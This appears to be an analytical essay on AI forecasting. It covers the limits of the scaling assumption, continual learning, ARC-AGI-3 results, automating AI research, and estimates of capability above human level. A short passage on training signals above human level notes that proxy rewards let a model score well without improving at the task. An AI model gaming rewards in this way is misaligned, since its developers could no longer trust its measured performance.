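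To update a model regularly, developers have to turn records of its work into useful training examples and prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills. One group of forum writers who looked at existing efforts knew of none that did both well enough. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is more optimistic about forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an October 2026 interview, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backprop, an algorithm that keeps resetting little-used parts of a network so that the network can keep learning.

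*Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* objects to treating regular retraining as a substitute for continual learning. If Anthropic trained a new model every month on successful programming sessions, it might get very powerful coding agents, but each agent would still not learn between releases. A month's delay is a small handicap in a field that changes slowly, but a large one in a project where each day's work depends on what the team learned the day before.

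Anthropic's leaders have been confident that the problem is solvable. According to Transformer, Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was easier than it seemed, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. In late November 2026, with about a month left for Douglas's prediction to come true, Patel still described current models as lacking basic learning abilities.

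### Learning from fewer examples

A child who hears 15,000 words a day will have heard about 22 million by the age of four. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens is trained on nearly a million times as much language, and far more than a person could read in a lifetime, yet people still learn some things better. The usual conclusion is that the brain learns more from each example.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because text captures only a narrow, abstract part of what people know about the world. According to IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), he estimates that a large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic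 nerve carries about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through vision alone.

In the first comparison, the child learns from much less data than the model, so the child must have a better algorithm. In the second, the child has as much data as the model, and the model may be getting the wrong kind. The remedy would be a new learning method under the first explanation and more video under the second.

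LeCun's comparison has some weaknesses. People blind from birth develop normal intelligence without that visual data, and much of the data is redundant because one moment of vision looks almost the same as the next. His conclusion also covers only text, while developers already train models on images and use reinforcement learning. To show that today's recipe can't reach human-level AI, he would need to show that adding images, video and practice wouldn't be enough. The article links LeCun's view to a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who thinks AI systems need to run simulations in virtual environments to gain physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. Developers already build virtual environments for reinforcement learning, so this remedy could turn out to be an adaptation of today's recipe.

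Poor data efficiency is compatible with the scaling assumption as long as developers can get more examples, because the recipe would still reach the target with more compute and data. It becomes a hard limit only where too few examples exist. For instance, few people have led a ten-year research programme, so a model that needed records of ten thousand such programmes couldn't learn to lead one from the available evidence.

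Kokotajlo suggests in the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update that a developer might compensate for an AI's need for more experience by pooling what all the deployed copies of a model learn. Suppose a person learns a job in 2,000 hours and an AI needs 1,000 times as much experience. If 100,000 copies each work 20 hours a day, they gain those 2 million hours in a single day. This could work well for jobs that many customers need. It would help less in one company's unusual codebase, where only a few copies ever work, and it wouldn't shorten a ten-year programme.

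Different training settings might also supply the missing ability. Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) proposes training very large networks with high learning rates and strong regularisation, which penalises overly complicated solutions. Gwern hopes such a network would abruptly stop memorising and begin to generalise as people do, but describes the proposal as speculative. If it worked, it could count as a major new method despite using familiar tools, because the gain over ordinary settings might be far larger at large scales than in small tests.

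### Whether a different algorithm is needed

Sutton thinks the problem is more basic. Supporters of scaling often cite his essay "The Bitter Lesson" because it argues that general methods that use more computation work best in the end. But in the interview he estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, and says that nobody used to speak of "continual" learning because all learning is continual. He and his former student Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep correcting its picture of the world. For the same reason, they consider synthetic data a big mistake. Their new company, Oak Lab, aims to build a system with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a brain uses.

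The figure of a quarter is an opinion, not a measurement. The argument from complexity is stronger, especially in fields like business or war, where models go out of date quickly. It has less force for an AI that works mainly on mathematics or software, because theorems stay true and the AI can test its ideas without a faithful simulation of the outside world.

Byrnes makes a related argument in *Foom & Doom 1*, which proposes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have yet to discover. He cites the human brain as proof that this core exists. People invented language, mathematics and science without examples to copy, and he thinks language models can't do the same. This is good evidence that a better learning method is possible, but weak evidence about the limits of the current one, since an inefficient method can sometimes reach the same result with more resources.

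Even if a new method is necessary, it may not be far away. Scott Alexander's 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted *a* years has a probability of *a*/(*a* + *t*) of lasting at least *t* more. The Transformer is nine years old, so the rule gives a 25% chance of an equally important discovery within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For a discovery as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives a 25% chance within about five years and a 50% chance within about sixteen. Alexander also expects companies to adopt a new method quickly if scaling stalls, because they have many proposals waiting and already own the computers.

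The rule is crude, and its answer depends on which past discovery one picks. It is mainly useful as a check on overconfidence. Byrnes, arguing from the other side, also warns against overconfidence. In a forum exchange, he rejected the claim that a new kind of AI had less than a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years, though he said he would hardly have objected to "less than 20%". He wrote that the method might already exist in a form that doesn't yet do anything impressive.

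### Limits that fell

Kokotajlo is skeptical of most claims about AI's limits because, in his view, AI has spent the past ten years overcoming supposed limits. He makes exceptions for continual learning and data efficiency. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had covered only a small part of the distance to human level on either, though he also finds it plausible that AI is only a few years from reaching it on both.

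Mathematics is a good example of Patel's general point. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023 and struggled with school competitions in 2024. In the autumn of 2026, an AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

This record is a good reason to doubt predictions that AI will stall. It is a weaker reason to believe the scaling assumption, because developers changed the recipe along the way, most visibly by adding reinforcement learning. When researchers overcome a limit, that only sometimes shows that the old method would have overcome it too.

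### The case of ARC-AGI-3

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests an ability close to the one the critics say is missing. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

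Scores rose by about 70 points in eight months, which makes it harder to treat the March scores as proof that the recipe couldn't learn an unfamiliar environment. But the rise supports the scaling assumption only if it came from scaling or minor adaptation.

Increasing compute without changing the recipe is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Nesov estimated that the compute of the largest training systems grows 3.55-fold a year, which is only 2.3-fold in eight months. Even on the steep curves that Khatri and colleagues measured for reinforcement learning, going from 1% to 70% of the possible gain takes about 15 times the compute. However, if reinforcement learning was a small part of OpenAI's total training compute, OpenAI could have increased it 15-fold without making the whole training run 15 times as large.

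| Possible cause of the rise | Evidence that fits | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Developers keep using more compute, especially for reinforcement learning | The score of a March recipe retrained with November's compute |
| Adaptation | The adapted setup added about 30 points, and developers can build similar games for practice | A list of the training tasks, and scores with and without the relevant ones |
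| A new method | The size and speed of the rise | A description of the architecture and the training algorithm |

The evidence is clearest for adaptation, because the change of setup alone accounts for the last 30 points. We can't tell from the scores what produced the first 70. OpenAI may have trained the model on many similar games, improved its general ability to explore, or changed the algorithm in a way outsiders can't see. The explanation matters because, if it was practice on similar games, the model has gained a skill but perhaps not the ability to pick up any new skill quickly.

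ARC-AGI-3 also tests learning only within the short span of a single game. Byrnes's argument concerns knowledge that builds up over months or years, so even a perfect score doesn't contradict it. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), recorded after the November results, still lists the rapid mastery of unfamiliar video games among the main advantages people have over AI. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, who expects slower progress than Kokotajlo does, predicts that by the end of 2027 AIs will be able to beat any game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games. Many of those games take dozens of hours, so they would test learning over longer periods than ARC-AGI-3 does.

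### Superintelligence and automated research are different targets

The claim that today's recipe can't automate AI research is much stronger than the claim that it can't reach superintelligence, though people often treat them as the same. If today's methods can produce AIs that do AI research well, those AIs might find the missing method, and the limits of the current recipe would matter much less.

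In a forum discussion with Byrnes, Eli Lifland leaned towards thinking that fairly large changes in method would come before superintelligence. He thought language models were more likely to scale to superhuman coding than to superintelligence.

Patel's change of view rests on the same distinction. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he expected AI with human-like abilities in the next decade or two and argued that models lacked capabilities that most jobs require. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. He still says that the models are worse than people at almost everything and can't edit his videos. But he now thinks that they can become excellent at AI research without the missing abilities, and that their research will then supply those abilities.

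Toby Ord has pointed out that AI systems prove theorems but show little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this but replies that AI research needs fewer new ideas than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter, which they can test by experiment. He cites Sholto Douglas's view that someone could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, since many researchers had already worked on attention, its central component. An AI that persistently combined known ideas might have found it.

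The last premise is that better learning algorithms are useful everywhere. Researchers invented the Transformer for translation and developed reasoning models on school maths and simple code, and both later proved useful in many other areas. An AI that is only good at AI research could therefore produce a general improvement.

Patel discusses Cindy Wu's objection that he had skipped the hard part. She argued that researchers have to turn vague goals into measures that a model can't game, then build data and environments around them, and that this is most of the work of creating general AI. Patel answered that good measures already exist, including the loss on text that a model hasn't seen, the number of open maths problems it can solve, and how fast a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

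Those measures cover some missing abilities better than others. An AI researcher can test data efficiency quickly by training small networks on little text and comparing their losses. Continual learning over long periods is slower to test. If the goal is a system that becomes an expert over a year of work, testing this directly may take a year, and running more copies doesn't shorten it. Researchers could use faster simulated worlds or shorter tasks, but they would need reason to believe that the results carry over.

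Byrnes disagrees with the conclusion itself. He expects language models to help researchers find the next paradigm only as earlier tools did, such as programming libraries and online archives of papers. He argues that if models are good at combining known concepts but bad at forming new ones, and the missing method requires new ones, they won't find it, however many copies a company runs.

One of his critics replied that current AI research has plenty of easy improvements left, and that fields such as statistics, deep learning and performance engineering already supply the concepts. Models wouldn't have to learn much on the job to do that work, because they learned so much in training. This seems right for ordinary improvements, but it's unclear whether the missing method is also a combination of known parts. The Transformer suggests it could be, but it is only one example, from a field that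 was then seven years into modern deep learning, and doesn't show that the next discovery will be similar.

A developer might also automate only part of its research. Another forum participant thought that scaling up existing approaches could plausibly make research staff ten times as productive, but that full automation would probably need different kinds of components. Critics answered that progress depends mostly on choosing the right experiments and having the compute to run them. Even so, partial automation would let people search for the missing method faster, without requiring any model to discover it alone.

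Well-informed people still disagree widely. According to Patel, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that accelerating AI research will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Sutskever's current view is less clear. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported in August that his company might soon show its first product. If that product is a language model, he may see continual learning as something to add to language models rather than a reason to abandon them.

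Forecasts in effective compute need the scaling assumption to hold only until AI research is automated. Until then, the reference recipe has to keep working, because there are no automated researchers to replace it. After that, automated researchers could develop a better recipe, so progress could continue even if the old one had reached its limit.

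## What more compute buys beyond the best human experts

Many forecasts continue to measure progress in effective compute after AIs have taken over AI research, because forecasters want to know how capable AIs become after that. The scaling assumption is hardest to test in this range. Up to the level of the best experts, developers can show a model examples of the work they want and pay experts to mark its attempts. Above that level, nobody can write the examples, and in many fields nobody can mark the answers reliably.

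### Training signals above human level

A model that predicts human text gets the lowest loss by writing as people do, mistakes included, but it can still do somewhat better than the people it learned from. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a Transformer on records of chess games and found that it sometimes outplayed every player in the data. To get this result, they made the model choose its most probable moves almost every time. If players make different mistakes but tend to agree on good moves, the most probable move works like a majority vote. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill denoising, and add that a model can also pick the right expert to imitate for each question or combine what several experts know. Denoising doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares, so on its own it probably can't take a model far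 beyond its best sources.

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind measured how much human examples hold a system back in the board game Go. They trained two networks of the same design. One learned to predict the moves of human experts. The other, AlphaGo Zero, started with random moves and played only against itself. Before each move it ran 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue, which usually found a better move than the network's first guess. Training then brought the network's first guess closer to the result of the search, and its judgement of each position closer to the game's actual outcome. A better network made the next search stronger, so AlphaGo Zero always had a slightly better player to learn from.

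The human-trained network stayed better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) puts the human-trained player's plateau at about 3,500 Elo and AlphaGo Zero's peak in that run at over 4,000. A 200-point Elo lead means a 75% chance of winning. If the plateau was real, no amount of compute would have brought the human-trained recipe to AlphaGo Zero's level, so AlphaGo Zero's effective compute has no finite value in units of that recipe.

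Self-play worked in Go because the rules settle who won. Most valuable work has no such rule, and *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) reviews the substitutes. Developers can train a second model to predict human ratings, have a language model judge the answers, or reward a model for reaching the same answer in many attempts. All of these are proxies, so a model can learn to score well without getting better at the task. If the judge is also learning, the two models can adapt to each other while performance on independent tests stagnates. Human review isn't a simple fix, because people may need an AI's help to find errors once tasks reach expert difficulty.

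Experts might still be able to rule answers out. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can't identify a disease but can say that it isn't cardiovascular. It shows that such partial answers are enough to evaluate a model and improve an AI system. But each one provides little information. With ten equally likely diagnoses, naming the right one provides 3.3 bits and excluding one provides 0.15 bits, so developers would need roughly 20 times as many judgements for the same amount of information.

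### Greenblatt's conversion

In June 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research tried to estimate what AIs would gain from more effective compute in this range. He guessed that once AIs had fully automated AI research, better software alone would add about six OOMs in the first year. For each OOM he assumed three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a gain in quality. He expressed the quality gain both as 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) within a profession and as a 20-fold better rank, such as going from the 1,000th best software engineer to the 50th. Once an AI is the best, a tenfold better rank means being the best on ten Earths instead of one.

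The table works through six OOMs.

| | At full automation | Change over six OOMs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running in parallel | 20,000 | 3^6, or about 730-fold | 15 million |
| Speed relative to a person | 50 | 1.25^6, or about 3.8-fold | 190 |
| Total labour, in human researchers | 1 million | About 2,800-fold | 2.8 billion |
| Rank in AI research | 10th best | 20^6, or 64-million-fold | Best of 6.4 million Earths |
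| Rank in related professions | 100th best | 64-million-fold | Best of 640,000 Earths |
| SDs relative to the best AI researcher | 0.5 below | 7.2 higher | 6.7 above |
| SDs relative to the best in related professions | 1 below | 7.2 higher | 6.2 above |

Greenblatt rounds his estimate up to 20 million AI copies working at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion human workers. The starting speed was 50 times human speed. He got this by multiplying 3 for never resting, 5 for thinking faster, 2 for better coordination, and 2 for switching between larger and smaller models as needed, then rounding the result, 60, down to 50. He thinks there is about an even chance that such a workforce could, within a year, transform technology as much as an extreme form of atomically precise manufacturing would.

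The conversion doesn't apply to a larger training run with unchanged algorithms. Such a run normally produces a larger network, so each copy needs more compute to run and the same chips can run fewer copies. Greenblatt gets both better models and more copies because some software improvements reduce the compute needed to run a model without making it more capable. Two developers can therefore have the same effective compute but very different numbers of AI workers.

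### Where the 1.2 standard deviations come from

The first source is exams. To compare two models, we convert each one's percentile among human test-takers into standard deviations from the mean, assuming a normal distribution, and subtract one from the other. The percentiles below are from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). We use the results for GPT-4 without vision because GPT-3.5 couldn't read images.

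| Exam | GPT-3.5 percentile | GPT-4 percentile | Gap in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar exam | 10 | 90 | 2.6 |
| GRE verbal | 63 | 96 | 1.4 |
| LSAT | 40 | 83 | 1.2 |
| GRE quantitative | 25 | 62 | 1.0 |
| SAT maths | 70 | 89 | 0.7 |
| SAT reading and writing | 87 | 93 | 0.3 |
| GRE writing | 54 | 54 | 0 |

The average gap is 1.0 SD. The models differ by 1 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute, which implies a gain of 0.7 to 1 SD per OOM. OpenAI found that the exam results came mainly from pre-training, so this gain measures the effect of scaling pre-training fairly directly. But the gaps range from 0 to 2.6 SDs, and the compute figure is an outside estimate based partly on what OpenAI charged for each model.

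Programming contests give a higher figure. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) places o1-preview at the 62nd percentile on the contest site Codeforces, o1 at the 89th and o3 at the 99.8th. The step from o1-preview to o1 is 0.9 standard deviations (SD), and the step from o1 to o3 is about 1.7. Greenblatt describes each step as roughly 1 SD, with about ten times the compute, and finds similar steps on the maths contest AIME.

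These percentiles depend on the choice of contest. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) rates o4-mini-high at 2,235 in educational rounds and 1,840 in rounds that combine the two hardest divisions. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between o1-preview and o1.

The tenfold steps also refer to reinforcement learning alone. Suppose o3's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training, o1's a tenth as much and o1-preview's a hundredth. Total training compute would then have risen only 1.8-fold from o1 to o3, and the gain would be more than 6 SDs per OOM. When a reader raised this problem, Greenblatt replied that reinforcement learning probably drove most of the improvement on these tasks, so counting it alone was reasonable. That may be true of programming contests, but then the figure is weak evidence about professions in which pre-training matters more.

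AlphaGo Zero improved even faster. Between hours 15 and 40 of its first run, its rating rose from about 2,400, roughly that of the 1,000th best human player, to about 4,000, somewhat above that of the best. Greenblatt counts this as 1.9 SDs for 2.7 times the training time, or more than 4 SDs per OOM. He lowers this to between 2 and 4, partly because a later version with a larger network seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings. He thinks the figure might be closer to 1 without search at runtime. The final AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with search, but only 3,055 when it played its network's first guess at every move.

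The longer history of computer Go is also evidence against a figure as high as 4, which would mean that a program goes from the level of the median player to that of the best in a large field with little more than one OOM. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman, and computers became faster by far more than one OOM in that time.

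The highest estimate comes from human brain size. One SD of brain volume is about 12%, so a tenfold increase is about 20 SDs. If each of those adds 0.3 SDs of IQ, a brain ten times larger would add 6 SDs. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann et al., 2022) pooled 86 studies with more than 26,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24, which lowers the estimate to about 5 SDs. The most extreme analyses of the same data gave correlations of 0.10 and 0.37, or 2 and 7.5 SDs per OOM. All these figures would halve if brain volume were treated as the size of a network whose training data grows with it, because an OOM of compute would then add only half an OOM of size.

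This extrapolation is the weakest of the four. It goes out to 20 SDs above average brain size, but hardly anyone's brain is more than 3 SDs above average. The correlation between brain size and intelligence may also reflect causes other than size, such as good health. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* points out that men and women differ substantially in brain size but very little, if at all, in average intelligence.

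| Source | SDs per OOM | What grows tenfold | Who sets the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | 0.7–1 | Effective compute, mostly pre-training | People who take the exam |
| Programming contests | 0.9–1.7 | Reinforcement learning | Contest programmers |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2–4 | Training time in one game, with search | Go players |
| Brain size | 2–6 | Brain volume, or compute for a larger network | The general population |

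The estimates disagree largely because they measure different things. An SD among contest programmers is a different amount of skill from an SD among everyone who takes the SAT, and an OOM devoted to one game should add more skill at it than an OOM spread over everything in human writing. Greenblatt chooses an estimate slightly above the language-model results because he expects returns to move towards those of brains as AI improves.

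The assumed rate of improvement matters a great deal over six OOMs. An AI that starts 1 SD below the best person ends about 3 SDs above that person if it gains 0.7 SDs per OOM, 6 above if it gains 1.2, and 29 above if it gains 5.

### Ranks and standard deviations part ways

Even if the rate were known, the two ways of expressing quality would give different forecasts. Let x be the number of OOMs of effective compute. In the rank model, the fraction of people better than the AI falls as 10^(−ax), by the same factor with every OOM. In the SD model, it falls roughly as 10^(−(bx)²), by a factor that grows with each OOM.

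In a profession of 2 million people, someone 2 SDs above the median ranks about 45,000th, someone at 3 SDs about 2,700th, and someone at 4 SDs 63rd. Someone at 5 SDs would be slightly better than the best person in the profession. At around 2 SDs, a gain of 1.2 SDs improves a person's rank 20-fold, so the two models give similar results for good professionals, but they differ near the top. The next table starts both models at 4 SDs.

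| OOMs added | Rank model (20-fold per OOM) | SD model (1.2 per OOM) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63rd best | 63rd best |
| 1 | 3rd best | Best of 5 Earths |
| 2 | Best of 6 Earths | Best of 6,400 Earths |
| 3 | Best of 130 Earths | Best of 34 million Earths |
| 6 | Best of 1 million Earths | Best of 2.5 × 10^22 Earths |

After six OOMs, the AI in the rank model is about 7 SDs above the median and the one in the SD model is about 11. Greenblatt thinks human variation probably ends between 7 and 9 SDs, which would put the second AI beyond any possible person.

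Results from within the human range can't settle whether the rank model or the SD model is right. The fraction of contestants who did better than the AI fell 3.5-fold from o1-preview to o1 and 55-fold from o1 to o3. Under the rank model, equal steps in compute should reduce that fraction by equal factors, so these results favour the SD model. But there are only two steps, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether they were equal. Greenblatt thinks AI progress near the top of the human range has been slower than the SD model implies, which would favour the rank model. The SD is also a problematic unit because test designers often scale scores to follow a normal distribution. The distance between the best person and a score 6 SDs higher therefore comes from the formula rather than from measurements.

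Greenblatt bases his case for using SDs above the human range on Go. He estimates that the best Go program anyone could train today with 10^25 FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs past the point where programs first beat the best human, and he thinks it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths. In the rank model, a program 3 OOMs past that point would match the best player from 8,000 Earths, and one 8 OOMs past it would match the best from 26 billion. So the example counts against the rank model only if the lead is less than about 7 OOMs. The billion-Earths comparison is also an intuition that can't be tested.

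### From games and proofs to other fields

Playing strength in games can be measured above human level because programs can play each other. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method to play Hex on boards of different sizes. Strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) also found that Elo ratings rose linearly with the logarithm of compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

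In Hex, a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Jones notes that this resembles a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute and the highest number wins. In that contest, having ten times the compute is equivalent to picking the best of ten players, which is the rank model with a factor of 10 instead of 20. The best-measured game therefore supports the rank model, whose predicted progress above the human range Greenblatt considers too slow.

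The lines in Hex stop at perfect play, and how far the best people are from that limit varies from game to game. According to *Truth From Zero?* (2017), DeepMind's programs were more than 1,500 Elo points above the best people in Go and shogi but less than 700 above them in chess, where good play often ends in a draw. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* reports that programs took 13 years to go from superhuman to perfect play, after which no program could do better against a perfect opponent. Other fields may also have limits. Greenblatt expects AI research to have plenty of room for improvement beyond the best humans, because the best researchers achieve far more than typical ones, but he accepts that returns might fall sharply just beyond the human range. The AI Futures Model's formula for research taste relies on a similar extrapolation from the human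 range.

Formal mathematics is closer to Go than most intellectual work is. A proof checker can accept or reject proofs of any difficulty, so the training signal doesn't get worse above human level. Patel gives the example of a Millennium Prize problem that an AI solved in the autumn of 2026. This shows that AI can already go beyond what mathematicians had achieved, though one result doesn't show how ability rises with compute. But mathematics has no equivalent of Go's evenly matched opponent, so someone has to supply problems of intermediate difficulty.

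Experiments can partly test whether skill from checkable tasks carries over to other work. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each. Training on maths problems with an automatic checker raised a maths score from 71.6% to 79.8% and the win rate in open-ended conversation from 4.3% to 29.9%. Training on chat requests, with rewards from a model of human preferences, raised maths almost as much, to 79.2%, and conversation to 61.2%. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions won only 30.3% of conversations. These models were small, and larger ones might transfer more skill. The conversations were also judged by another AI. But the reward that worked better for conversation came from human preferences, which become less reliable as a model's work moves beyond what people can judge.

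In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton expect AI agents to become superhuman by learning mainly from the results of their own actions. Real-world outcomes can replace human judgement in some fields, but they arrive at very different speeds. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, whereas an AI that learned to design drugs from clinical trials might wait five years for each result.

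## How forecasts go wrong if the assumption fails

A forecast in effective compute may be too early or too late, depending on how the scaling assumption fails. An example with invented numbers shows how large the errors can be. Suppose the target is six orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute away, and effective compute grows by 1.2 OOMs a year, half from more hardware and half from better software. The naive forecast is then five years.

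To compare the failures, we need a unit of capability that doesn't change with the recipe. We define one step as the improvement that one OOM gives with today's recipe. The target is six steps away, and the naive forecast assumes that each further OOM will add one step.

| What happens | Calculation | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|
| The scaling assumption holds | 6 ÷ 1.2 | 5 |
| Case 1: the recipe stops improving after three steps, and researchers take five more years to find a new method | 2.5 + 5 + 2.5 | 10 |
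| Case 2: after three steps, each OOM adds only half a step | 2.5 + 5 | 7.5 |
| Case 3: after one year, a new method makes each OOM worth two steps | 1 + 2 | 3 |
| Case 4: hardware stops growing, and software progress continues as before | 6 ÷ 0.6 | 10 |
| Case 4, if half of software progress depended on growing hardware | 6 ÷ 0.3 | 20 |

### A recipe that stalls or weakens

The ten-year forecast in case 1 assumes that investors stop paying for bigger computers while AI isn't improving, so that progress resumes where it left off. If hardware instead keeps growing at 0.6 OOMs a year during the search, developers will have three OOMs more of it when they find the new method. If the method can use all of it at once, the first large training run covers the remaining three steps, and AI reaches the target after 7.5 years. AI would seem stuck for five years, then improve enormously within months.

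In case 2, the result depends on where the curve bends. If it bends after x steps, the time to the target is

x/1.2 + (6 − x)/0.6 years.

That gives 9.2 years if the bend comes after one step and 5.8 years if it comes after five. A late bend adds little error to this forecast, but it would add more to a forecast with a more distant target.

### A better method

Something like case 3 has happened recently. Epoch AI finds that after OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score on its Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A forecaster who extended the slower trend would have expected a 30-point rise to take five years, but at the faster rate it takes just over two.

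These figures are in points per year rather than points per OOM, so faster growth in compute could explain part of the acceleration. The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in several measures, but notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

A forecast's errors can also cancel out. Suppose the recipe stalls after three steps, researchers find a new method a year later, and that method makes each OOM worth two steps. They reach the target after 2.5 + 1 + 1.25 = 4.75 years, close to when the naive forecast predicted. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the old recipe would have reached the target.

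### Hardware that stops growing

In case 4, unlike the others, today's training methods keep working. The error comes from treating hardware and software as separate sources of growth. Some algorithms become more valuable as training runs grow, and researchers need compute for experiments, so a halt in hardware growth also slows software progress.

The assumption that software progress slows by half roughly matches Forethought's estimate of how much more slowly algorithms would have improved at constant compute. But that estimate includes the one-off switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. Without another change of that size, software progress at constant compute could be much slower, and the target could be more than 20 years away.

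A slowdown is more likely than a complete halt. If hardware growth falls by half, the forecast becomes 6.7 years with independent software progress, 8 years if half of that progress depends on hardware growth, and 10 years if all of it does, as *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes. When researchers' labour is taken into account, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%, only slightly less than the 50% cut without it.

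*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Under these projections, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. If the curve also bends, as in case 2, the delay for AI that completes week-long tasks half the time grows from two years to seven.

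### The late tail

Most forecasters give a range of dates. Suppose a forecast has a median of five years to reach the target, with a 10% chance of less than 2.5 years and a 10% chance of more than ten (a lognormal distribution). Suppose also that today's training methods might stall before reaching it, and that finding a new method would then delay the target by a fixed number of years.

| Chance of a stall | Length of the search | Median | 90th percentile |
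|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5 years | 10 years |
| 10% | 20 years | 5.4 years | 22 years |
| 20% | 5 years | 5.9 years | 12 years |
| 20% | 20 years | 5.9 years | 25 years |
| 40% | 20 years | 8.4 years | 27 years |

With a 20% chance of a stall, the median moves by less than a year however long the search takes, because the other 80% of outcomes still arrive on the old schedule and determine the median. The 90th percentile falls among the outcomes with a stall, so a longer search pushes it later. Two forecasters can therefore nearly agree on the median and still differ by more than a decade on the 90th percentile.

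A better method can bring a target forward by at most five years, but a stall can delay it by any number of years. The slowdown in compute growth that *Slowdown After 2028* predicts would lengthen the late tail even without a stall, because progress toward any target not reached by about 2030 would be much slower. The two problems would also make each other worse, because disappointing results from the training recipe would likely lead investors to slow spending on hardware.

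### Breakthroughs recorded as a trend

The model's figure of 0.6 OOMs of software progress a year has to come from past data, and breakthroughs can distort it. For example, software might have improved by three OOMs over the past five years, two from a single breakthrough and one from ordinary improvements. The average is 0.6 OOMs a year, but ordinary improvements alone add only 0.2. Without another breakthrough, effective compute grows by 0.8 OOMs a year and reaches the target in 7.5 years. Two more breakthroughs of the same size would cut that to 2.5 years if they arrived soon enough.

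The average describes neither future well. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 7.2. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as is usually estimated, that one invention equaled nearly two years of progress.

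If a new method's advantage grows with scale, a single invention can look like steady research progress instead of a sudden jump that a careful forecaster might spot. Suppose the advantage grows as the square root of compute, and hardware adds 0.6 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute a year. The measured software multiplier then rises by 0.3 OOMs a year even if nobody invents anything else. That rise looks like a trend in research, but it ends when hardware stops growing.

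A change of slope causes a related error. In case 3, AI improves by 2.4 steps a year after the new method arrives. In the old recipe's units, this counts as 2.4 OOMs of effective compute a year. The forecaster subtracts 0.6 for hardware and attributes the other 1.8 to software. But the new method also doubled the improvement from each OOM of hardware, so hardware growth accounts for 1.2 of the 2.4 steps. If hardware growth stopped, software would add 1.2 steps a year instead of the predicted 1.8, even if research didn't slow down.

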